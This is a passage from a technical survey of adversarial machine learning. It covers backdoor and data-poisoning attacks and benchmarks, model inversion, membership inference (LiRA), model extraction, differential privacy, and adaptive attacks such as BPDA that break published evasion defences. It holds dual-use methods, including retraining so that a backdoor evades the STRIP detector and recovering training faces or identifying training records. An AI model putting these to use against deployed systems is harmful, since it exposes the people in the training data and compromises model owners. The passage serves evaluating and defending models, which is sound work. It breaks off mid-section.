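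STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image, as *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) acknowledges in extending the method to other kinds of data. A trigger that works only on stop signs may fail when STRIP blends the sign with a picture of a dog. An attacker who can retrain the model can also remove the entropy difference. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) did this by adding a penalty for any change in entropy. Ordinary and triggered inputs then had almost identical entropy. Clean accuracy fell from 99.12% to 97.36%, and accuracy on triggered inputs fell from 99.97% to 95.16%.

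### Poisoning attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, were among the first to test these attacks in one framework. They began by recreating each attack's original CIFAR-10 experiment, averaging 100 trials with randomly chosen images and models:

| Attack | Poisoned images | What the victim trains | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
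| Feature collision | 50 | all layers of a pretrained AlexNet variant | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 | last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | a narrow ResNet, from scratch | 86% |
| Hidden trigger | 800 | last layer of a pretrained AlexNet variant | 69% |

These scores can't be used to rank the attacks because the victim models are too different. When Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one condition at a time, success rates often fell sharply. Ordinary data augmentation, in which training images are randomly flipped and cropped, reduced the success rate of feature collision to 51% and of Convex Polytope, the forerunner of Bullseye Polytope, to 19%. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate was as low as 18% on a ResNet-18. Limiting pixel changes to 8/255 weakened all four attacks, some of which had originally used "clean" images that were visibly distorted.

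The researchers also argued that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attacker's budget, since success can depend on the size of the dataset even when the percentage stays the same. Their baselines for Convex Polytope and the clean-label backdoor both used 1% poison, but that meant five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images for the first and 500 among 50,000 for the second.

### BackdoorBench

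BackdoorBench (2022) runs backdoor attacks and defences through one training pipeline and publishes the results on a leaderboard. For each defence, it reports how often attacks still succeed and how much accuracy on clean data falls. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that the reported drop in accuracy can be misleading for three of its 16 attacks.

The benchmark trains most of its poisoned models for 100 epochs while gradually reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the first reduction is set for epoch 100, after training has ended, so the learning rate never drops. The attacks' own code scheduled these reductions for runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. The resulting models have lower accuracy before any defence is applied, so a defence that includes more training can appear to improve them.

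Xu and colleagues tested this explanation with a control model for each attack. It had the same training recipe but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. They then swapped the learning-rate schedules and measured how three defences based on fine-tuning changed the control's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training recipe | Original schedule | Swapped schedule |
|---|---|---|
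| WaNet | +1.84 | −0.78 |
| BadNets | −0.50 | +2.08 |

The apparent gain depended on the training schedule rather than the attack. Fine-tuning an undertrained model does improve it, but not by removing a backdoor. This distorts comparisons between attacks, though it doesn't change the ranking of defences within one attack, since they all start from the same model. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two had based a claim of no loss of accuracy mainly on the affected results.

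The defences also harmed control models, which had no backdoor to remove. Under the BadNets recipe, seven of the eight defences reduced accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth, ABL, ruined most of the control models it was tried on. All of these runs used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the losses may differ on larger images.

BackdoorBench can also fall behind new attacks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it and similar collections, including BackdoorLLM for language models, have changed little since their release. Their results don't cover backdoors hidden in a model's architecture or added by a compiler.

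### Larger datasets and other poisoning rates

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They then ran about 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four network architectures. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

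The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 averages, in per cent. NAD and AIBD repair a model after training, while PDB acts during training.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Attack success, 1% poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 20% poison | Clean accuracy, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 63.5 | 57.9 | 95.3 | 46.5 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 33.2 | 64.5 | 25.0 | 62.1 |
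| PDB | 71.6 | 36.7 | 64.8 | 20.7 | 60.5 |
| AIBD | 3.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 23.1 | 3.1 |

AIBD's attack success of 0.1% would look excellent without the clean accuracy beside it. The model had become almost useless.

Spectral signatures probably did badly at the higher rate because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If all the poison has one label, a 20% rate adds 10,000 poisoned images to that class, so the genuine images become the outliers. NAD and PDB seem to do better with more poison, but the averages at each rate cover different attacks. Narcissus can poison only images of its target class, which limits it to 1% of CIFAR-100, so the 20% results exclude it and probably look better as a result.

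On ImageNet, only Metasift, which selects clean data before training, kept attack success at or below 1% with a clean accuracy of roughly 66–80%. The other defences left the backdoor working, destroyed the model's accuracy or didn't finish. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several results.

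## Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction

An attacker without access to the training data can use a trained model to reconstruct typical inputs (model inversion), identify training records (membership inference) or train a copy of the model (model extraction).

### Inversion by gradient descent

The inversion attack in ART is MIFace. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, designed it in 2015 to recover a person's face from a face-recognition model and the person's name. It resembles a targeted evasion attack with no perturbation budget and a blank image as its starting point:

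1. Start with every pixel at zero, or with an image that the user supplies.
2. Compute how each pixel affects the model's score for the chosen class, and move the pixels in the direction that raises it.
3. Repeat until the score passes a threshold, progress stalls or the steps run out.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's model inversion documentation gives defaults of 10,000 steps, a step size of 0.1, a threshold of 0.99 and a window of 100 steps for judging progress. Fredrikson and his co-authors used 5,000 steps and otherwise the same settings. The attack needs continuous inputs and a gradient for each class, so it doesn't work on a decision tree.

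The original paper is inconsistent about the threshold. The attack minimises a cost of 1 minus the class score, and the printed algorithm stops when that cost falls to 0.99, which corresponds to a score of only 1%. A model that scores 40 people equally gives each 2.5%, so the attack would stop after one step. The intended threshold was presumably a score of 99%. ART users can avoid the ambiguity by checking the score of each image they get back.

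### Why the result may be an average

MIFace's objective does not refer to individual training records. Suppose a person wears glasses in four of their seven training photographs. The model has to recognise the person with and without glasses, so the reconstruction may show a faint pair that matches none of the photographs. IBM Research describes the output as "representative averages", although ART's documentation calls it "the inferred training samples".

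How much a class average reveals depends on the class. The average of one person's face images can identify that person, while the average of many images of the digit 7 reveals almost nothing.

A high score from the attacked model doesn't show that an inversion attack succeeded, because the attack searches for inputs that score highly. Fredrikson and colleagues instead tested whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces. They inverted three models trained on photographs of 40 people, then asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick the reconstructed person from five photographs or answer that the person was not there. For softmax regression, the simplest model, workers were right 75% of the time overall and identified the person in up to 87% of the line-ups that included them. Random guessing among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time. Softmax regression was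 the least accurate of the three models at recognising faces, with a 7.5% error rate, but it was the easiest to invert. Inverting the two deeper networks produced fainter or blurrier faces.

On larger images the method breaks down, as *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) points out. A deep network may give a high score to an image that looks like noise, for the same reason that adversarial examples exist. Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, introduced an attack that uses a generative model to avoid this. The attacker trains an image generator G on public pictures, such as faces of other people, and searches over the generator's input z instead of over pixels:

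```
maximise  score of the chosen class for G(z)
```

Every candidate image now looks like a face. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* extends the search to a distribution of images for each class. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021) describes another approach, which trains a second network to turn the classifier's predictions back into inputs.

These images are harder to judge than MIFace's because a generator can add sharp, realistic details that it learned from public faces. A convincing portrait may therefore not resemble the victim. Researchers often use a second classifier to identify the person, but an image that fools the first classifier may also fool the second.

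### Attribute inference

In the simplest form of attribute inference, the attacker runs the model on a record with each possible value of its missing field, then favours values that are common and give the known outcome. When Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on a decision tree trained on survey data, the attack wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a person had watched pornographic videos in the past year.

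The online service that hosted the tree also published how many training records had followed each branch. The researchers used those counts to infer the sensitive answers of people in the training data, with no false positives on two models. The attack was much less precise for people outside the training data, which is good evidence that the model leaked information about the people it was trained on and not just general patterns.

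The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *attribute inference* module includes an attack that trains its own model, a neural network by default, to predict a missing field in a record. The user supplies the other fields and a list of possible values for the missing one. A tester should compare the attack's results with guesses based on the other fields alone, because people can often estimate a salary from age and occupation without attacking a model.

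### The simplest membership tests

ART's rule-based attack treats a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly, as pepr's *ART Inference Attacks* explains. It works because models usually do better on data they have already seen. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

```
50% + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2
```

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 99.94% training accuracy and 93.63% test accuracy. A rule that labels an example a training-set member whenever the model classifies it correctly would be right 53.2% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but it would mislabel 93.63% of the non-members.

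The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can also train an attack model to tell members from non-members by the target's predictions, according to its *membership inference* documentation. This requires known examples of both, which the model's owner has but an outsider usually doesn't. An outsider can instead train shadow models that imitate the target. The outsider chooses their training data and so knows which records each model was trained on. A classifier trained on the shadow models' outputs can then attack the real target.

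### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Suppose two attacks each test 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 600 | 80 |
| Non-members flagged | 400 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% |
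| True-positive rate | 60% | 8% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 60% | 99% |
| Precision if 10% of people are members | 14% | 90% |
| Precision if 1% of people are members | 1.5% | 45% |

Attack A has the better accuracy, but when it labels someone a member, it is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Attack B gives no useful information about most people, but it identifies 80 members almost without error. If membership means that somebody was a patient in an HIV study, B does far more harm. A privacy test therefore has to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. It also needs enough non-members, because with 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.1% depends on a single record.

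*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that a well-known attack behaves even worse than Attack A. The attack flags records on which the model has a low loss, and it was about 60% accurate on a CIFAR-10 model. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Every record in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member, so the attack could reliably identify non-members but not members.

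### The likelihood-ratio attack

A low loss is poor evidence of membership because some records are easy for any model. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) takes this into account by studying each record separately:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it.
2. Note each model's probability p for the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
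3. Fit one normal distribution to the models that saw the record and another to those that didn't.
4. Convert the target model's probability in the same way, and divide its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second.

Suppose the target model gives two pictures the same probability, 99.3%, which is about 5 on the logit scale. For an unusual picture, shadow models average 6 if they trained on it and 2 if they didn't. For an easy picture, they average 5.2 and 5. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 55 for the unusual picture, which is strong evidence that the target trained on it, and 0.98 for the easy one, which is almost no evidence either way.

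An offline version takes less computation. It trains only models that haven't seen the record, then estimates how likely the target would be to show such high confidence if it hadn't seen the record either. In the example, a score of 5 or more would occur about 0.1% of the time for the unusual picture and half the time for the easy one.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with older attacks on CIFAR-10:

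| Attack | Accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Loss with a separate threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Accuses only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack with separate thresholds ranked second-lowest by accuracy, but it identified many more members at the low false-positive rate than the first two attacks. LiRA did best on both measures but used 256 shadow models. Training them one after another would take about 26 hours at the reported six minutes per model.

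### How much well-trained models leak

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that tests of LiRA often exaggerate the danger because they attack models that are far too confident about their training data. They retrained such models with more data augmentation, dropout and other standard protections against overfitting. They also fine-tuned models that had already learned from ImageNet, which is a form of transfer learning. True-positive rates are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

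| Training | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 true positives | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.63% | 10.27% | 69.30% | 15.79% |
| Less overfitting | 94.09% | 2.72% | 68.24% | 3.10% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 97.00% | 0.52% | 83.56% | 2.37% |

Most of the leak disappeared with little or no loss of accuracy. The test doesn't cover the ImageNet pictures used in the earlier training, so anyone whose sensitive data went into that stage would need a separate test.

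Jebreel and Sánchez also changed how the attacker sets the threshold for calling a record a member. Most tests set it using the target model's own members and non-members, which an outsider can't do. When the researchers set it using shadow models and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate on the second CIFAR-10 model averaged 0.033%. Precision was about 91% if members made up 10% of the population and 67% if they made up 1%. That is weak evidence that any one person is a member, but it could still give an investigator a useful list of possible members.

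The list of flagged records may also change from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a study of six attacks in which, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, two runs agreed on fewer than 40% of the records that either flagged. In Jebreel and Sánchez's own runs, the rankings of records by vulnerability were more consistent than the classifications.

Low average leakage can hide serious risks to individuals, such as a hospital patient with a rare disease. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for some records. In a *Nature* study of medical AI, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that the number of highly exposed patients rose substantially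 with model capacity, and that under-represented groups faced disproportionate risk.

### Were the test data drawn fairly?

LiRA assumes that each shadow model learns from a fresh sample of the population. In practice, testers draw all the samples from one dataset, so the samples overlap and the models resemble each other too closely. Jälkö and colleagues show that this makes attacks look stronger than they are. If each model trains on N records from a pool of N₊, the variance due to sampling shrinks by a factor of about

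```
1 − N / N₊
```

ML Privacy Meter, a specialist library for membership inference, trains on half the pool, so this variance falls by about half. Suppose the averages for members and non-members are 1 apart and both true variances are 1. The attack should then rank a random member above a random non-member 76% of the time, but halving both variances raises the estimate to 84%.

The simplest correction divides the measured variance by the factor above. This brought the estimates close to the reference values on medical images. It overcorrected on a table of census records because some of the variation came from randomness in training, which doesn't depend on the pool. Estimating the two sources of variation separately worked better but required shadow models trained on different fractions of the pool.

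A second problem arises when testers combine scores from many records and apply one threshold. A combined false-positive rate of 1% could mean 10% for one record in ten and 0% for the rest. In Jälkö and colleagues' experiments, combining scores this way overstated average vulnerability. Standardising each record's scores by its own non-member distribution fixed most of the error and needed 64 shadow models, compared with 4,096 for the reference estimate.

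Tests on language models have a cruder version of the sampling problem. If the members are articles from before the model's training cutoff and the non-members are newer articles, a classifier can separate them by date without using the model at all. The Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing* summarises work that recommends splitting the data at random, or planting random unique sequences in the training data and testing whether the attack finds them. Both methods need the developer's cooperation or a model the tester trains, so tests of other companies' models have to rely on less certain statistical corrections.

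### Copying a model

Two extraction attacks in ART, Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, train a neural network on queries labeled with the target model's outputs, so the attacker doesn't need labeled data.

An attacker may need only a few queries to copy a simple model. Suppose a service returns the value of the toy classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the attacker knows it is linear. The input (0, 0) returns the constant, −5, while (1, 0) returns −2 and (0, 1) returns −1. Subtracting the constant from the last two values gives the weights 3 and 4, so three queries produce an exact copy. If the service returns only labels, the attacker has to search for the boundary and cannot learn the scale of the weights, because doubling all three numbers leaves every label unchanged.

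Matching a model's accuracy is easier than matching its behaviour. If the target and the copy each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, they agree on every image when their errors are identical, but on only 800 when they fail on different images. A competitor who wants a free product may care only about accuracy, while an attacker who wants a surrogate for evasion attacks needs a copy with similar decision boundaries. Agreement on ordinary images doesn't guarantee similar boundaries, so the attacker has to test altered images too.

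### Restricting the output

Hiding the gradients makes inversion slower. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated the gradients from the model's scores, which takes about two queries per pixel for each step. Their pictures had 10,304 pixels, and each query took about 0.07 seconds. Inverting the softmax regression model still took only about a minute, but they calculated that the two deeper networks would take 50 to 80 days per face.

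Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the attack from producing a recognisable face, even on the softmax model. The paper describes the drawback as negligible, and the predicted label rarely changes. But a clinic that ranks patients by risk would see both 0.98 and 0.999 as 1.00.

*Label Only Model Inversion* (2022) introduced an attack that works even when the model hides its scores. It checks which labels the model gives to points on a sphere around an image, then moves towards the centre of the target class. Its results were better than those of existing black-box attacks and comparable to those of white-box ones. ART's rule-based membership attack also works without scores, since it needs only the label.

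### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. Its strength is also written ε, but this has nothing to do with a perturbation budget. In the basic definition, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The same limit applies to membership inference:

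```
true-positive rate  ≤  e^ε × false-positive rate
```

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate above 0.27%. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times the false-positive rate, so at 0.1% the guarantee puts practically no limit on the true-positive rate. The model may still resist known attacks, but the tester has to measure this. Differential privacy protects a record even from an attacker who knows all the others. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.inference.reconstruction* simulates this situation by trying to recover one missing row.

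IBM tested both strengths on a random forest that predicted income from census data. With ε = 1, test accuracy was 79%. Anonymisation that grouped each person with at least 99 others gave 81%. Always predicting the more common income group would be right about 76% of the time on this dataset, though IBM describes the losses in accuracy as minimal. IBM measured the attack by its accuracy, precision and recall, not by true positives at a low false-positive rate.

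Researchers disagree about the drawbacks for larger models. Georg Kaissis, a co-author of the *Nature* study, says in a Technical University of Munich announcement (TUM, 2026) that the changes do not affect the model's calculations. Jebreel and Sánchez write that differential privacy inevitably makes models less useful and takes much more computation. Their own training methods reduced leakage without these drawbacks, but do not guarantee protection for the most exposed records.

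### ART and specialist tools

ART is convenient for a first check because the same library can attack a random forest, a neural network or a table of stored predictions. If its rule-based attack finds a large gap between members and non-members, the model is leaking membership information. If the gap is small, the tester still needs an attack that works at low false-positive rates. ML Privacy Meter includes LiRA, and Carlini and colleagues released their own code, but both require shadow models and the sampling corrections described above.

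ART's inversion module contains only one attack, MIFace. Ecosyste.ms' *Model Inversion Attack ToolBox* lists a specialist library with newer attacks and defences such as transfer learning and label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities. According to the title of one paper the library implements, label smoothing can protect privacy or make inversion easier, so a defence that helps against one attack needs testing against the others.

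## Defences in the toolkits and attacks adapted to them

ART sorts its defences against evasion by where they act. Some change the input, the output or how the model learns. Others transform a trained model, flag suspicious inputs or certify that small changes to an input cannot alter the prediction. Researchers have since broken many of these defences, usually with attacks designed for each one.

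### Changing the input

The user passes an input defence to the estimator when creating it:

```
squeeze = FeatureSqueezing(clip_values=(0.0, 1.0), bit_depth=4)
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    ...,                              # same settings as before
    preprocessing_defences=[squeeze])
```

The preprocessing defences in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*art.defences.preprocessor*) have two settings that control whether they act during training, prediction or both. By default, JPEG compression acts at both stages, with a quality of 50 on a scale from 1 to 95, and feature squeezing acts only at prediction.

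Both methods discard fine detail in the hope of removing the attack's changes with it. Feature squeezing rounds each pixel to fewer levels. ART's default of 8 bits leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged, so the user has to choose a lower bit depth.

Rounding pixel values to 4 bits leaves 16 possible levels, 17 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose an attack raises every pixel by 8 steps. For nine out of every 17 pixel values, rounding removes the change. For the other eight, it moves the pixel to the next level, which increases the change to 17 steps. If pixel values are evenly spread, the average change is still 8 steps. Rounding can defeat an attack that ignores it, but an attacker who knows about it can concentrate on the pixels that will move to another level.

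### Changing the output or the trained model

Output defences round the class scores, add noise to them or return only a label. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump get around them, and a white-box attacker can target the model without the output step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an undefended network whose logits are very finely rounded. Gradient attacks fail because every gradient is zero or undefined, but the rounding does not make the network more robust.

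Defensive distillation changes the model itself. The developer trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" such as 100, then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The developer then runs the second network at temperature 1, where its logits are so far apart that cross-entropy gradients can round to zero, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 100. Dividing the logits by a large constant restores the gradients, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a simple way to break the defence.

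### Detecting attacks

A detector is meant to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It will also reject some ordinary inputs, so a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an input and checks how much the logits move. It detects examples from standard attacks because they are unusual. PGD tends to produce very confident errors, and Carlini–Wagner produces errors very close to the decision boundary.

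Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by picking an ordinary image from another class and altering the input until its logits matched that image's. The original paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Matching the logits lowered it to 17%, and accounting for the detector's noise lowered it to 0%. Every altered image still fooled the classifier.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

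Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

```
minimise over θ   the average of  [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]
```

The inner part looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. If the inner attack is too weak, the model may learn to resist only that attack.

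TRADES, which ART offers for PyTorch, separates accuracy from stability:

```
L(f(x), y)  +  β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))   subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

The first term trains the model to classify the original images correctly. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the original and altered images. A larger β puts more weight on keeping those probabilities the same, which often lowers accuracy on the original images somewhat.

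Adversarial training has withstood adapted attacks better than most defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it remains robust in tests, but it scales poorly with model size, its robustness doesn't carry over to other threat models, and it lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established as a way to certify ℓ2 robustness, classifies many copies of an input with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, and p is above 50%, the label cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

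```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.58. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, three times the certified radius. The radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 2.7 brightness levels per value.

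The tester has to estimate p from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius would rise only to 0.95. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) objects that such guarantees cover only small ℓ2 changes and require thousands of samples per input.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network on its own. It doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since a model can give the same wrong label to an image and to all similar images. The Shadow Attack, which ART includes, exploits this with a change that is hard to see but larger than the certified radius, so the altered image receives a certificate for a wrong label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the attack as breaking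 certified defences, but the attack doesn't disprove the guarantee, which never covered changes of that size.

ART also supports interval methods, which pass a range of values through the network instead of a single image. For the toy classifier at (3, 2) with ε = 1, f must lie between 5 and 19, so the label cannot change. In a deep network the ranges can grow much too wide, because the method doesn't track how values depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although it is always 0. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. Certification code can also be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

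### Gradient masking and how attacks get around it

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing its adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence's design can cause it. A step such as rounding may have no useful gradient, randomness may make each gradient unreliable, or a very long computation may make gradients vanish or explode.

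"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for attacking defences that contain steps without a useful gradient. The attack runs the real defence when computing predictions, but substitutes a similar, differentiable function for those steps when computing gradients.

Suppose a defence rounds both inputs of the toy classifier to whole numbers. At (3, 2), the gradient is zero, so FGSM changes nothing at any budget. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass but ignores it in the backward pass, which gives the gradient (3, 4). FGSM with ε = 1.51 then moves the input to (1.49, 0.49). The defence rounds this to (1, 0), where f is −2, so the attack succeeds. Without the defence, the attacker needed a budget of 1.71, so rounding made this point easier to attack, although it looked perfectly robust when FGSM used the zero gradient.

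ART's default gradient for input defences treats the defence as if it changed nothing, which is a simple form of BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this approximation works fairly well for JPEG compression and simple filters, which change clean images little, but much less well for diffusion purifiers. A user who adds a purifier to ART should override the default gradient, or the model may look more robust than it is.

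Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws. Suppose raising a pixel increases the loss by 3 in half of the draws and lowers it by 1 in the other half. An attack that uses one draw moves the pixel the wrong way half the time. The average change is +1, so an attack that uses EOT raises the pixel. ART provides EOT versions of several image transformations, including rotation, cropping and brightness changes.

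When a defence runs a long optimisation of its own, the attacker can sometimes avoid working backwards through it by searching over a different variable. For example, if the defence replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs.

### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table shows accuracy under attack where the researchers also quoted the original result.

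| Defence | Data | Originally reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. BPDA broke this defence by replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp. Combining the encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the developers trained the model against a weak attack.

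The input transformations included JPEG compression, reduced bit depth and total variance minimisation, all of which ART offers. BPDA was enough to attack the first two. The third also drops pixels at random, so attacking it required EOT as well.

The attack partially succeeded against Defense-GAN, which rebuilds an image with a generator before classifying it, and worked on 45% of MNIST images. The two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training. The model by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

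### Thirteen defences in 2020

After 2018, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences to see whether this had solved the problem. Nearly all of the original papers had tried some adaptive attack, but every defence proved weaker than reported. Some of the CIFAR-10 results, as accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack:

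| Defence | ε | Originally reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |

Breaking the ensemble took hardly any new ideas. Its developers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original then lowered it to zero.

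The error-correcting defence's code applied an exponential function and then took logarithms. These steps cancel mathematically but make the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that removed them and used a better loss reduced accuracy to below 20%, and repeated targeted attacks reduced it to below 5%.

Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the predictions. The same model without this step already had 42.5% accuracy under attack, so the defence added almost nothing. The evidence for ME-Net, which drops pixels and reconstructs the image, is more favourable. Even without adversarial training, its underlying network kept at least 10% accuracy when attacked directly, which suggests that training on reconstructed images helped a little.

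A standard library could have prevented a mistake in one of the 13 papers, which used its own version of PGD without the sign function. As a result, the attack barely changed the image when gradients were small. It succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy loss and on more than 32% with another loss. The difference between losses is usually only a few percentage points.

### Why a library's standard attack is rarely enough

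A standard test can miss weaknesses in a defence. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. The tests may have used different trained networks, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

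That attack relied on code from Foolbox, and the researchers worked out which parts of the library to use against the defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences.

AutoAttack may be enough to test an ordinary adversarially trained network, but a defence that adds rounding, randomness, extra networks or a detector needs to be tested with an attack designed for it, even if every attack in the library has already failed to break it.

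### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Even adversarial training can mask gradients by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Accuracy for two of them, in per cent:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
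| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

A developer who chose between the two networks by clean accuracy and a short PGD test would pick the unstable one, even though its accuracy under AutoAttack was only half that of the other. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the unstable network far more often than PGD did, which is a strong sign of gradient masking.

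The researchers then counted how many of ten training runs had this problem, meaning that accuracy under PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack. The learning rate was 0.1:

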